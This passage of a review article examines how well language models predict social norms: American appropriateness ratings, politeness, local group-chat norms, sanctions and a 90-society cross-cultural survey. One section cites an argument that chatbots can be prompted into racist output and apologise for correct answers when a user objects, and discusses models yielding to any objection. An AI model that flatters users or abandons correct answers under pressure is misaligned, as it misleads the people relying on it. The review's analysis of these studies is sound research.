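Strimling and colleagues reply that the participants were really reporting a shared norm. This is partly plausible, since a person who enjoys swearing may still give swearing in church a low rating. But they rely partly on research into pluralistic ignorance, where people misjudge what others privately think. They take this research as evidence that people constantly try to infer others' attitudes. It is also evidence that a person's own view can differ widely from their estimate of everyone else's, as it did for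 the landlords in the 1972 study.

A better comparison gives people the same task as the models, as the group did in a follow-up published in *Communications AI & Computing* in 2026. The models still outperformed the average person, so their lead isn't just a result of people and models answering different questions. In their 90-society study, Eriksson and colleagues look back on this work and describe the models as more accurate than most human participants. That claim is smaller than saying the models beat all 555, and the evidence for it is stronger.

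Dolan (2024), in *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds*, reports an earlier comparison in which Claude, Microsoft Copilot and you.com's assistant did better than people when both took the same situational judgment test. But the test involved picking the most effective response to a difficult social situation, which is a different skill from rating how acceptable a behaviour is.

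### Waving in one's own room and reading in church

The table shows the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was furthest from the American average, with the other models' estimates for comparison.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.7 | 3.0 | 8.9 | 7.9 | 8.4 |
| Read in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
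| Run at a football game | 4.6 | 7.8 | 5.7 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| Read on a downtown sidewalk | 4.5 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Run in one's own room | 5.2 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 6.2 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Read in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Drink water at a job interview | 5.4 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.9 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

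GPT-4.5 made the largest error, on waving to a friend in one's own room, while the other three models were within about a point of the human average. The scenario is odd because there is little need to wave to a friend in the same room, and GPT-4.5 may have rated it lower for being odd.

Strimling and colleagues suggest that people asked about reading in church thought of hymns, prayers and scripture, while the models rated it as if someone were reading a private book during the service. Reading in class has the same ambiguity, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated it about five points too low, as if the student were reading a novel. Strimling and colleagues think such errors may show a limit of learning from text, because resolving the ambiguity takes experience of how people behave in these places. But GPT-5's rating for the classroom was almost exactly right, and its rating for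 church was, if anything, too high. This suggests that a language model can resolve the ambiguity, so the limit probably isn't in text itself.

Strimling and colleagues offer explanations for two other errors, though they admit these are speculative. The models may have rated kissing in a cinema too high because films and novels show more of it than other moviegoers would like. Every model rated mumbling in a cinema at least two points too low, perhaps because mumbling is usually seen as bad, even though it is the considerate way to talk there.

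In seven of the table's ten scenarios, people's average was between 4.0 and 5.4, close to the middle of the scale, while GPT-4.5's estimate was above 7 or below 1.5. An average in the middle can mean that people are lukewarm or that they disagree. For running at a football game, some raters may have pictured a fan in the stands and others a player on the field. GPT-4.5's estimate seems to reflect only one reading. Eriksson and colleagues similarly found that newer models' estimates for a single society varied more from scenario to scenario than the survey averages did. The models exaggerate how much the setting and the behaviour matter, at least when people themselves are undecided.

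Claude Sonnet 4 also often reused a few numbers, such as 1.25, 3.25 and 7.85. None of the values it used most were between 4.25 and 6.75, so it had trouble giving a middling rating.

### Different models, similar mistakes

On GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios, the other models' errors went in the same direction as GPT-4.5's 24 times out of 30. Because GPT-4.5's errors determined which scenarios are on that list, the full set of 555 is a better test. Across the full set, Strimling and colleagues found that the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29, for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, to 0.60, for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

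Noise in the human data explains a small part of this overlap in the models' errors. Each human average comes from a few dozen ratings and is slightly off, which shifts every model's error on that scenario in the same direction. With a standard error of 0.32, this would produce a correlation of only about 0.1, so most of the overlap must come from the models.

Shared errors make a second model's opinion less useful than it looks. If four models had equally large and completely unrelated errors, averaging their answers would halve the typical error. With correlations like these, which average about 0.5, it would cut the error by only about a fifth. This agrees with the group's follow-up, in which pooling the models helped little. *Wisdom from Diversity* found that averaging several models' responses to headlines chosen to elicit bias could increase the bias, because the models were too alike.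 A weighted method of combining the answers worked better.

If three assistants agree on whether a joke was out of place, their answer therefore deserves only a little more confidence than one assistant's answer would.

### Learning norms from text

People learn norms partly from experience, such as being frowned at, seeing others frowned at, or being told by a parent to lower their voice. Some theories of embodied cognition hold that social understanding requires bodily experience of social situations. Strimling and colleagues argue that their results count against the strong version of this view, since the models have no bodily experience of settings such as churches or lifts. The results are compatible with moderate versions, which allow people to learn norms from descriptions of other people's experience.

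This seems right but limited. The results show that written language contains enough information to predict average American ratings closely, even for behaviours that few people would write a rule about. They don't show that experience is unnecessary, because the people who wrote the text had it. The models also didn't strictly learn from text alone, since their developers trained them on human judgments of their answers, a form of social feedback, and some of them learned from images.

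Text may even be a better source than experience for learning people's average judgments. One person sees a few workplaces and a few hundred dinners, while a model's training data includes the accounts of millions of people. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a model accepts a statement more readily the more often people endorse it in that data, and they cite a description of language models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". If so, the models' accuracy on averages is unsurprising and is little evidence of whether they learn or reason as people do.

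*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people and language models are more alike than this suggests. According to the theory, people also act by completing patterns, in effect asking what a person like them does in a situation like this one. The American results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because a system could produce accurate averages in many ways.

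Häggström warns that a model may know a norm without following it, just as a person may. Strimling and colleagues tested only knowledge. Häggström quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the examinations for officials in imperial China, which selected people who could write convincing essays on Confucian ethics, whether or not they lived by it. A rating task is also easier than conversation because it names both the behaviour and the setting, whereas a listener has to notice which features of the setting matter.

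### Which cup the speaker means

Suppose someone setting a table asks a household robot to bring "the cup", and the kitchen has two, one clean and one with coffee dregs in it. The words fit both cups, but a person would bring the clean one without thinking, because people don't serve guests from dirty cups. If the speaker were washing dishes, the same words would mean the dirty one.

Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, call this norm-based reference resolution and built a test for it named SNIC (Situated Norms in Context). Its norms come from everyday physical tasks such as cleaning, tidying and serving, and people checked the material. According to the paper, no earlier dataset tested this skill. Collections of norms concentrate on morality and etiquette, and tests of common sense don't isolate the role of norms.

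Even the strongest models that Abrams and colleagues tested struggled to identify and apply the norms consistently. They had most trouble when a norm was implicit or underspecified, or when two norms conflicted. In a kitchen, for example, norms might conflict if the only clean cup belonged to a flatmate who hates lending it.

This is compatible with the American study. A model could give a very low rating to serving guests from dirty cups and still fail to use that norm when somebody asks for "the cup", because the request doesn't mention serving or dirt. GPT-3.5 had a different problem with the Chinese dialogues, where it found relevant norms fairly well but applied them badly. The poor results on SNIC show that high accuracy on a rating scale doesn't reliably indicate how well a model uses a norm nobody has mentioned. They don't show that a model would misjudge a rude remark, because SNIC's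 norms are more about objects than manners.

### Polite answers about a bad poem

Politeness is a second case in which a speaker has to use the context. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) uses scenes from a 2020 study in which one character asks another for an opinion on something such as a poem or presentation. Each scene gives the second character's true opinion, rated from 0 to 3 hearts, and whether he wants to be informative, kind, or both. Zhao and Hawkins added a version with no stated goal.

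In the first experiment, the models chose from the same eight replies as the people in the original study. Each reply combined "was" or "wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". Zhao and Hawkins compared how often people and models chose each reply. The rank correlation was 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.73 for the best open model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama. It was 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to zero for small models. All of these models are now old.

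When a performance deserved no hearts and the speaker wanted to be both honest and kind, people preferred "wasn't terrible" to "was bad", and so did the best models. When the goal was only to inform, people often said plainly that the work was bad, but models sometimes still used soft wording. In most scenes a model also gave the same reply nearly every time, while people's choices were spread over several. This is another case of under-dispersion, and giving the models varied personas didn't change it.

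Choosing from eight replies shows little about how people normally speak, so in the second experiment 156 people and three models wrote their own replies to the scenes. Only 35 of the 1,248 replies Zhao and Hawkins collected used the "wasn't terrible" construction, which means the first experiment had tested a real but rare strategy.

Another 156 people compared the replies without being told who had written them, and preferred the model's in 66% of cases. The preference was strongest when the goal was to inform (72%) and weakest when the scene gave no goal (58%). The models also adapted better to the goal. When evaluators saw two replies from the same source, one of them written for a different goal, they picked the right one 66% of the time for people's replies and 75% for models'.

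These results don't show that models are politer than people in real life. The human writers were online participants with no friend to offend and little reason to polish their wording. The evaluators had no personal stake either, and someone whose own poem was being discussed might prefer a clumsy reply that sounded sincere.

Zhao (2026), in the thesis version of *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, trained a simple classifier that could tell models' replies from people's with about 83% accuracy. People used casual words such as "awesome", while models tended to use "fabulous" and "excellent". A classifier could also predict the speaker's goal from a model's reply about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for a person's reply and 25% by chance. The models seem to have a standard way of being kind and a standard way of being informative, which probably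 helped the evaluators match replies to goals.

The most important difference for users is the kind of politeness models use. Linguists distinguish positive politeness, which builds rapport through compliments and interest, from negative politeness, which avoids imposing on the listener through hedges and indirectness. Zhao and Hawkins found that models overused negative politeness, even when the news was good. Two older models first labeled the replies for this analysis, and Zhao checked every label by hand, but he acknowledges that other researchers might label some replies differently.

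For example, in one scene the speaker thinks a poem deserves two hearts out of three and wants to be informative. A person wrote that the poem had merit and was "pretty good". A model wrote that it liked most of the poem, but there was "definitely room for improvement" in a few places. Both replies fit two hearts, and many writers would find the model's more useful. But if a model adds reservations to nearly everything, the writer can't tell whether this poem needs more work.

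## Working out a group's unstated norms from its conversation

A group can have norms that differ from how people usually behave. Suppose the students in a course chat respond to a bad exam result by asking which question went wrong, and never by offering sympathy. A newcomer who writes "I'm so sorry" does what most people would do but still sounds out of place. The students' habit is a local norm, which is a norm that members of a particular group follow without stating it. A model has to infer this norm from examples of members following it and from their reactions when somebody breaks it, because knowing the average American's view of sympathy doesn't help here.

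Two 2026 benchmarks by researchers at Humalike test whether a model can work out a group's norms from its conversation without being given a list of them. In *LoSoNA* the model sees only examples, while in *SCENE* the other members also react to its mistakes.

### One reply to a group chat

Each item in *LoSoNA* is a chat of 20 to 34 messages. In two or three of these messages, members follow a hidden norm, and most of the rest are ordinary talk. The model plays one of the members, and the last message calls for that member to reply. A generic polite reply will usually break the norm. The model writes one message, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether it follows the norm.

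In one chat, the model plays Tariq, a colleague on a team of software engineers whose unstated norm is to point to a resource instead of answering a question. Marcus asks for the command that bypasses a cache, and Chloe names the file that explains it. Javi asks for the passing score of an exam, and Elena refers him to the certification portal. Elena later asks for a rollout's start date, and Javi says it's in the release calendar. Javi then asks which Workday category covers the education stipend. Qwen2.5-72B failed because it named a category, while Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by replying that the HR wiki documents it. The judge doesn't check whether the wiki has such a page, and in most workplaces an answer like Qwen's would be more welcome.

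A passing reply doesn't always show that the model inferred the norm. In another item, members of a running chat defend whomever Marco insults. Qwen passed without a hint, but its reply repeated most of a sentence another member had written earlier, and a polite stranger might have defended the victim too. To limit such cases, the researchers first gave each final message to an earlier Gemini model without the examples, and discarded the item if the reply followed the norm. They then chose 38 items by hand, covering 22 norms.

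### Four prompts, eight models

The researchers ran every chat under four sets of instructions, none of which named the norm:

- Naive: write your next message, with no further advice.
- Elicitor-only: reply only to the latest message, and use the earlier ones just to understand the situation.
- Style adaptation: use the earlier conversation to understand the tone, relationships and local habits.
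- Norm-informed: use it to understand how the group tends to respond, and bear in mind that it may contain a repeated pattern or norm.

Each model replied three times to each item and passed if at least two replies complied. The table gives the percentage of items passed.

| Model | Naive | Elicitor-only | Style adaptation | Norm-informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 84.2 |
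| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4 | 44.7 | 44.7 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9 | 31.6 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 31.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 23.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got the best score, 84.2%, in the norm-informed condition, where models were given a hint. Without the hint, it passed only 36.8% of the items. With it, Gemini passed 18 of the 24 items it had failed and still passed all the others. Claude Fable 5 gained 34 points to Gemini's 47, but it started higher and finished only one item behind. The other models gained little or nothing from the hint, and Mistral did worse with it.

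Gemini's gain may be overstated, because Gemini judged its own replies and because the screening had removed items that its predecessor passed by default, which probably lowered its naive score. But Claude Fable 5 also made a large gain, and the screening used no Claude model. The overall pattern held when Claude Opus 4.8 rescored the replies. If anything, the judge was too strict, since it accepted 29 of a sample of 100 replies and the researchers accepted 38.

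### Missing the norm or not acting on it

A model that breaks a local norm may have missed it, or may have noticed it and kept to its usual manner anyway, perhaps because sympathy seems right whatever the group does. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, the prompting results favour the first explanation. Both could work out and follow most of the norms once a prompt mentioned that there might be one, so they didn't lack the ability. A lack of permission to fit in doesn't seem to be the reason either, because the style-adaptation prompt drew their attention to local habits and both scored exactly the same with it as with the elicitor-only prompt. The norm-informed prompt mainly gave them a reason to look for a pattern.

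This evidence is indirect, because nobody asked the models which norm they had detected. The hint may also have led a model to give more weight to a habit it had already detected. For the six models that gained little, either explanation is possible. When the researchers told models to find similar earlier messages and imitate the responses, scores could come close to the maximum, so writing a suitable reply isn't the main difficulty.

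Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, separated the two explanations more directly, though in a grid world instead of a chat. A newcomer moves around a simulated café or shop for 200 steps while other agents follow an arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by. A red cross marks anyone who breaks it. The newcomer then has to complete new tasks without breaking the rule. When the models had to infer the rule, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0% of tests and Claude Opus 5, the best model, in 55.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its earlier failures came from not knowing the rule.

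The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. It saw other agents make 173 such moves without penalty, but gave up the belief only after it received a penalty itself. This may help explain the low naive scores on *LoSoNA*, where a model can learn only from examples of compliance.

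Even a model that detects a pattern may fail to distinguish a norm from a habit. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer model join a debate among other models. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain symbol, and otherwise answered "No response." With only a memory of past debates, the newcomer rarely followed the rule, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet. Adding a separate component to identify the norm helped. But some members had quirks that nobody enforced, and the versions of the newcomer that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. They kept copying even when a quirk, such as opening with a sonnet, used up most of a 200-word limit. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which children copied fewer unnecessary actions when copying had a drawback.

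Matching behaviour alone doesn't establish a norm, because a norm also involves shared expectations, as *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues about groups of models. A model can pass a *LoSoNA* item by copying a group's habit without understanding that the group expects it.

### How models respond to sanctions

Jacniacki and Bilski put the model in a live chat with three or four members, all played by Gemini 3 Flash. The chat starts empty and lasts up to eight turns. Each time a member writes something or adds an emoji, the model can write, react or stay silent. If the model breaks the hidden norm, the others penalise it by adding a disapproving emoji, ignoring the message, dropping a hint, objecting openly, changing the subject or mockingly imitating it.

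The repair rate is the share of these sanctions after which the model backs down within three turns, by apologising, retracting or changing its style. To measure adaptation to peers, Jacniacki and Bilski took the episodes in which the model broke the norm at least once. They calculated the rank correlation between the number of times others had demonstrated the norm before the first violation and the share of the model's later actions that also broke it. A negative value means that models that had seen more examples tended to repeat the mistake less.

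| Model | Repair rate | Correlation between examples and later violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only the first two correlations are distinguishable from zero, and both are modest. For Claude Opus 4.7, the number of examples accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how often it repeated the mistake (0.334² ≈ 0.11, using ranks). Learning from the examples may not explain all of this relationship, since norms that come up often in a chat may also be easier to follow.

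The stronger models were hardly better at avoiding the first mistake, partly because the chat starts empty and a model often has to act before it has seen any examples. Out of 1,000 episodes each, the other participants sanctioned Claude Opus 4.7 in 547 and Mistral in 573. The models differed more in what they did after the first mistake.

Open objections led to repairs most often (80.4%) and mocking imitation least often (61.4%). Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models don't always recognise irony as disapproval. Open objections may also work better because they make clear what the model should change.

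The repair rates may be too high, at least for the quieter sanctions. In one printed episode, the norm is to answer factual questions in a word or a line. Claude Opus 4.7 answers a yes-or-no question with a 15-word sentence, and a colleague carries on without replying to it. The judging model labelled the lack of reply a sanction and Claude's next message a repair, although that message was longer than the one that broke the norm. A colleague who was just busy would have done the same. To interpret the rates, we would need to know how often models change their style when nobody reacts.

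The norms in *SCENE* come in opposing pairs, so a model with one fixed style will fail on one side of each pair. On average, the models complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address, but only 64.3% when it used formal address, and every model showed this gap. In a chat where everyone writes "Mr Barkley", a model would often write "Barkley" anyway. Titles are easy to see, so the model may well have detected the norm and still followed its default style.

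### No human baseline in either chat benchmark

Neither *LoSoNA* nor *SCENE* tested human newcomers on the same task, though the researchers checked some of the judges' verdicts by hand. We don't know, then, whether 84.2% is better or worse than a person would manage. Two or three examples in about 27 messages is little evidence, and the people who selected the chats already knew the norm when they judged the examples clear. A human newcomer might also do better after a hint that there was something to look for.

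*NormGym* also tested people, who completed the tasks without breaking the rule in 88% of cases, compared with 55.3% for Claude Opus 5. But the human figure counts only the best of about four attempts at each of 25 rules, so a typical person would score lower. Li and colleagues collected the human data mainly to show that the tasks were solvable. Participants said they had relied mostly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes, whereas the models learned mainly from their own mistakes.

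### Conforming to norms and being bound by them

Even a model that inferred and followed every local norm wouldn't be bound by them as people are, Browning and LeCun argue in *AI Chatbots Don’t Care About Your Social Norms* (*Noema*, March 2023). When a person says something offensive or dishonest, others get angry, gossip or keep away, and the speaker may feel shame. One lie can make people doubt the speaker's whole character, so even selfish people have a reason to watch what they say. A chatbot usually conforms because it predicts what a person would plausibly say, but it has no reputation to defend and feels nothing when it lies. Browning and LeCun think this explains why a changed prompt can turn a polite chatbot into a racist one, and why a chatbot may apologise for a correct answer when a user calls it wrong.

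This argument is partly about behaviour. The essay describes chatbots as unmotivated by how others react, but the repair rates suggest that newer models do change what they write after disapproval. However, a model that gives way to any objection, which is the fault the essay describes, would also have a high repair rate. The members in *SCENE* are instructed to sanction only real violations, so a better test would include mistaken objections, to see whether the model gives way to those too.

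The rest of the argument is about having something at stake, and repair rates are little evidence of that. Jacniacki and Bilski count an apology as a repair, but Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce the wording of apologies by echoing people, and that there are reasons to doubt they can really apologise. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that to assert something, a speaker must be capable of being sanctioned by those it talks to, and that fine-tuned language models fail this condition. If they are right, the disapproving emojis in *SCENE* give the model information without penalising it. Each episode starts from an empty chat, so the model doesn't carry a bad reputation into the next one.

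Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that no behavioural test could settle whether a model is bound by norms. On this account, being bound by norms means having a place in a practice where members hold each other responsible, and better performance can't give a model that place. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could. Benchmark results therefore can't refute the claim, but the claim also doesn't predict how a model will behave in a chat. It matters more for deciding who should answer for an insult the model writes.

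## Differences between cultures

People who ask a chatbot about manners abroad often name only the country, so the model has to rely on what it learned about that society in training. Its accuracy on American norms is a poor guide to its accuracy on another country's, because a model can predict the American average without predicting how other countries differ from it. In September 2026, Eriksson and colleagues tested this by comparing four models with a survey of 90 societies.

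### 150 scenarios in 90 societies

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports the survey, which ran from July 2023 to May 2024. In it, 25,422 people rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours, such as flirting, arguing and reading a newspaper, in 10 situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. The scale ran from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each person rated only some of the 150 scenarios, and a society's average for one scenario is based on a median of 54 ratings. Some ratings are missing because local researchers, following ethics rules, left out kissing in Saudi Arabia and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

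Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people from each society would give each scenario. They asked every question five times and averaged the answers. They tested GPT-5 first, and its results led them to hypothesize that models understate the differences between societies and that models represent those differences better for vulgar behaviour. They registered both hypotheses before querying the other three models, so they are unlikely to have picked out patterns that arose by chance.

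### Size and pattern

A model can misjudge how much societies differ or which ones are stricter. In the following example, which uses invented figures, people in three societies rate calling the company president by first name, and two models estimate each society's average rating.

| | Survey average | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| Society B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Society C | 2 | 0.5 | −2 |

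Model X puts the societies in the right order, and its cross-cultural accuracy (the correlation) is 1, but it makes them far too similar. Its compression (the ratio of the spreads) is 0.25, meaning that its estimates differ by a quarter as much as the survey averages do. Model Y's estimates differ by the right amount, so its compression is 1, but they put the societies in reverse order, and its correlation is −1. An employee moving from Society A to Society C would learn from Model X that first names become more acceptable, though not by how much. From Model Y, he would wrongly learn that they become less acceptable.

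The four real models had both faults. The table shows compression and cross-cultural accuracy, each averaged over the 150 scenarios. The last column shows the correlation across scenarios within each society, averaged over the 90 societies.

| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
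| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Sampling noise in the survey explains little of this. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, compression was still only 0.47 to 0.54, and the cross-cultural correlations were only 0.26 to 0.40.

The high correlations within societies are weak evidence that a model can judge the norms of a particular society, because societies largely agree about which scenarios are worse than others. For example, people nearly everywhere think laughing is more appropriate at a party than at a funeral. A model could therefore score well on this measure by using a single worldwide list of ratings, with no information about any particular country.

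Within a society, the models' estimates varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much from scenario to scenario as people's average ratings did, so the estimates were not simply cautious.

### How much the country estimates add

By a rough calculation, users gain little from the models' country-by-country estimates. Suppose a model has the worldwide average for a scenario right and errs only in how far each society departs from it. If the variance of the survey averages is scaled to 1, the model's mean squared error is 1 + c² − 2rc, where c is its compression and r its cross-cultural correlation. A model that gave every society the worldwide average would have a c of 0 and an error of 1. With each model's average values of c and r, the error is 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini and 1.00 for Claude. On a typical scenario, three of the four models would therefore do about as well if they ignored the country.

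The formula also shows that compression is a less serious fault than poor ordering. If GPT-5's estimates had the right spread but were no better ordered, their error would rise to 1.46. Keeping estimates close together reduces error when a forecaster can't tell which societies are stricter. Eriksson and colleagues say that the models may lack information about particular societies, or may have information that the prompts don't elicit, and that their tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

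The models also did less well against individuals than they had in the American study. On average over the 90 societies, Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to a society's averages than 82% of its respondents did, compared with 58% for Gemini, 55% for GPT-5 and 46% for GPT-5.4. These figures varied widely between societies. GPT-5.4's ranged from 2% to 92%. One reason the models did less well is that all four were too strict. GPT-5.4's estimates averaged 0.64 points below people's ratings, and Claude's averaged 0.19 points below.

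### Kissing and talking

Cross-cultural accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. The table gives GPT-5's correlation for nine of the 15 behaviours, averaged over the ten situations. The survey also asked what someone who disapproved of the behaviour would see as the main problem, and the last column shows how often people chose "vulgar" rather than "inconsiderate" or "lacks sense".

| Behaviour | GPT-5's cross-cultural accuracy | Share choosing "vulgar" |
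|---|---|---|
| Kiss on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirt | 0.58 | 46% |
| Curse or swear | 0.42 | 46% |
| Laugh out loud | 0.28 | 16% |
| Shout in anger | 0.23 | 20% |
| Argue | 0.16 | 15% |
| Bargain | 0.12 | 13% |
| Read the newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talk | 0.07 | 13% |

GPT-5 predicts fairly well where people mind flirting and swearing, but it can hardly predict where they mind arguing, bargaining or simply talking. The other models ranked the behaviours in much the same order.

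Across the 15 behaviours, the models' average accuracy correlated at 0.88 with the vulgarity share. Vulgarity still predicted accuracy in all four models when Eriksson and colleagues held the amount of disagreement between societies constant, with partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. This suggests that the link isn't fully explained by societies differing more about kissing, which would give a model more to detect. Concern about inconsiderateness didn't predict accuracy, and accuracy was slightly lower where people thought the behaviour lacked sense.

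The researchers tentatively suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so the training text contains more about them. For example, travel guides warn tourists about kissing in public, but few mention reading a newspaper on a bus. The study covered only 15 behaviours, so a handful could produce much of the pattern, although it remained when the researchers removed each behaviour in turn.

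The human survey suggests another explanation, compatible with theirs. Whether people consider something vulgar depends almost entirely on the behaviour. The situation accounts for only 9% of the variation in concern about vulgarity, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for lacking sense. The survey also found that societies that put care and liberty above loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive in general, and especially about vulgar behaviour. To rank societies by how acceptable they find kissing, a model may therefore need only a rough idea of how traditional each society's morals are, and the same information will work for all ten situations. Ranking them on talking takes more detailed information, such as in which societies people talk during films. Nobody has tested this explanation on the models.

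### Richer societies

The models made smaller errors in more developed societies. After Eriksson and colleagues removed each society's overall offset, the correlation between error and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure combining income, education and life expectancy, ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. The most obvious explanation is that more of the models' training text comes from rich countries.

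When the researchers controlled for how unusual a society's norms are and how widely its average survey ratings vary from scenario to scenario, most of the link between development and error disappeared, and in GPT-5.4 the small remaining association was reversed. The variation in ratings mattered more. The models gave widely varying ratings for every society, so they came closest where people's ratings also varied widely, which was more often the case in developed societies. The adjustment isn't decisive, because development and the variation in ratings are closely correlated (0.71) and a regression can't fully separate them.

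Another of their analyses also found no sign that models know Western societies better than others. For each society, they measured how much of its departure from the worldwide average a model reproduced. GPT-5 reproduced about 25% in the West, 25% in Africa, 28% in Latin America and 38% in Asia.

### The default society and the language of the prompt

Models show a clearer Western bias when the prompt names no society, answering much as they do for the United States. GPT-5's ratings without a named society differed from its estimates for the United States by 0.11 points on average, and from its average for all 90 societies by 0.19. Claude's were slightly closer to its estimates for Australia than to those for the United States. Eriksson and colleagues also ranked the societies by how typical they were in each model's estimates. The United States came between 40th and 81st, so the match can't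 be explained by the United States being typical.

All of these prompts were in English, but respondents had answered in local languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 of the scenarios for 16 societies in the language of each society's survey.

| Model | Cross-cultural accuracy, English | Cross-cultural accuracy, local language | Compression, English | Compression, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
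| GPT-5 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

Questioning the models in local languages improved their ordering of societies a little and the spread between societies more. Claude's spread doubled while its correlation hardly changed, which suggests that much of the new variation had little to do with real differences. A model may use a rating scale differently in Turkish than in German, which would create differences between societies that aren't there.

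The researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four of those countries' languages. When the questions about each country were in its own language, the estimates from GPT-5.4 and Gemini followed the surveyed differences more closely, but those from GPT-5 and Claude did not. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner test because respondents in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the difference between these two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic.

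### Who answered the survey

These results depend on a survey whose respondents don't represent their countries. They were volunteers whom local researchers recruited by email, social media and survey companies. In the average society, 70% were students and the average age was 28. If a model correctly estimated what Brazilians in general think, the study could count the estimate as wrong because it differed from the answers of Brazilian students.

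Eriksson and colleagues reply that the survey also asked about values that nationally representative surveys cover. Its societal averages correlated with those surveys at 0.73 for freedom of choice on matters such as divorce, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.85 for belief in God. This is good evidence that the samples capture broad moral differences. But those subjects resemble kissing much more than reading a newspaper, so the correlations best support the survey where the models already do fairly well.

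Their other reply is that averages from students alone were almost identical to those from the full samples, with a correlation of 0.98. But students made up most of the full samples, so this is only weakly reassuring. Asking GPT-5 explicitly about university students was a better test. Its cross-cultural accuracy in 54 societies was then 0.30, compared with 0.28 with the general prompt, so a mismatch between students and the general public probably isn't the main problem. If students in different countries resemble each other more than their parents do, the real differences between societies are even larger than the survey suggests, and the models understate them even more.

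Careless answers could also distort the comparison between societies. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the survey's attention checks, and *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that the pass rate varied widely between societies. People who tick boxes at random pull their society's averages towards the middle of the scale. A society with many of them would differ from its neighbours for reasons no model could predict. Its ratings would also vary less between scenarios, and the models tended to make larger errors where ratings varied less. The survey's conclusions held among the participants who passed, but the comparison with the models includes everyone.

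The study also gives little evidence of how well the best models could do with more reasoning. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered without reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did reason and had slightly higher cross-cultural correlations, so reasoning may help a bit. Eriksson and colleagues didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, though they used them to review drafts of the paper.

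### Country, value or rule

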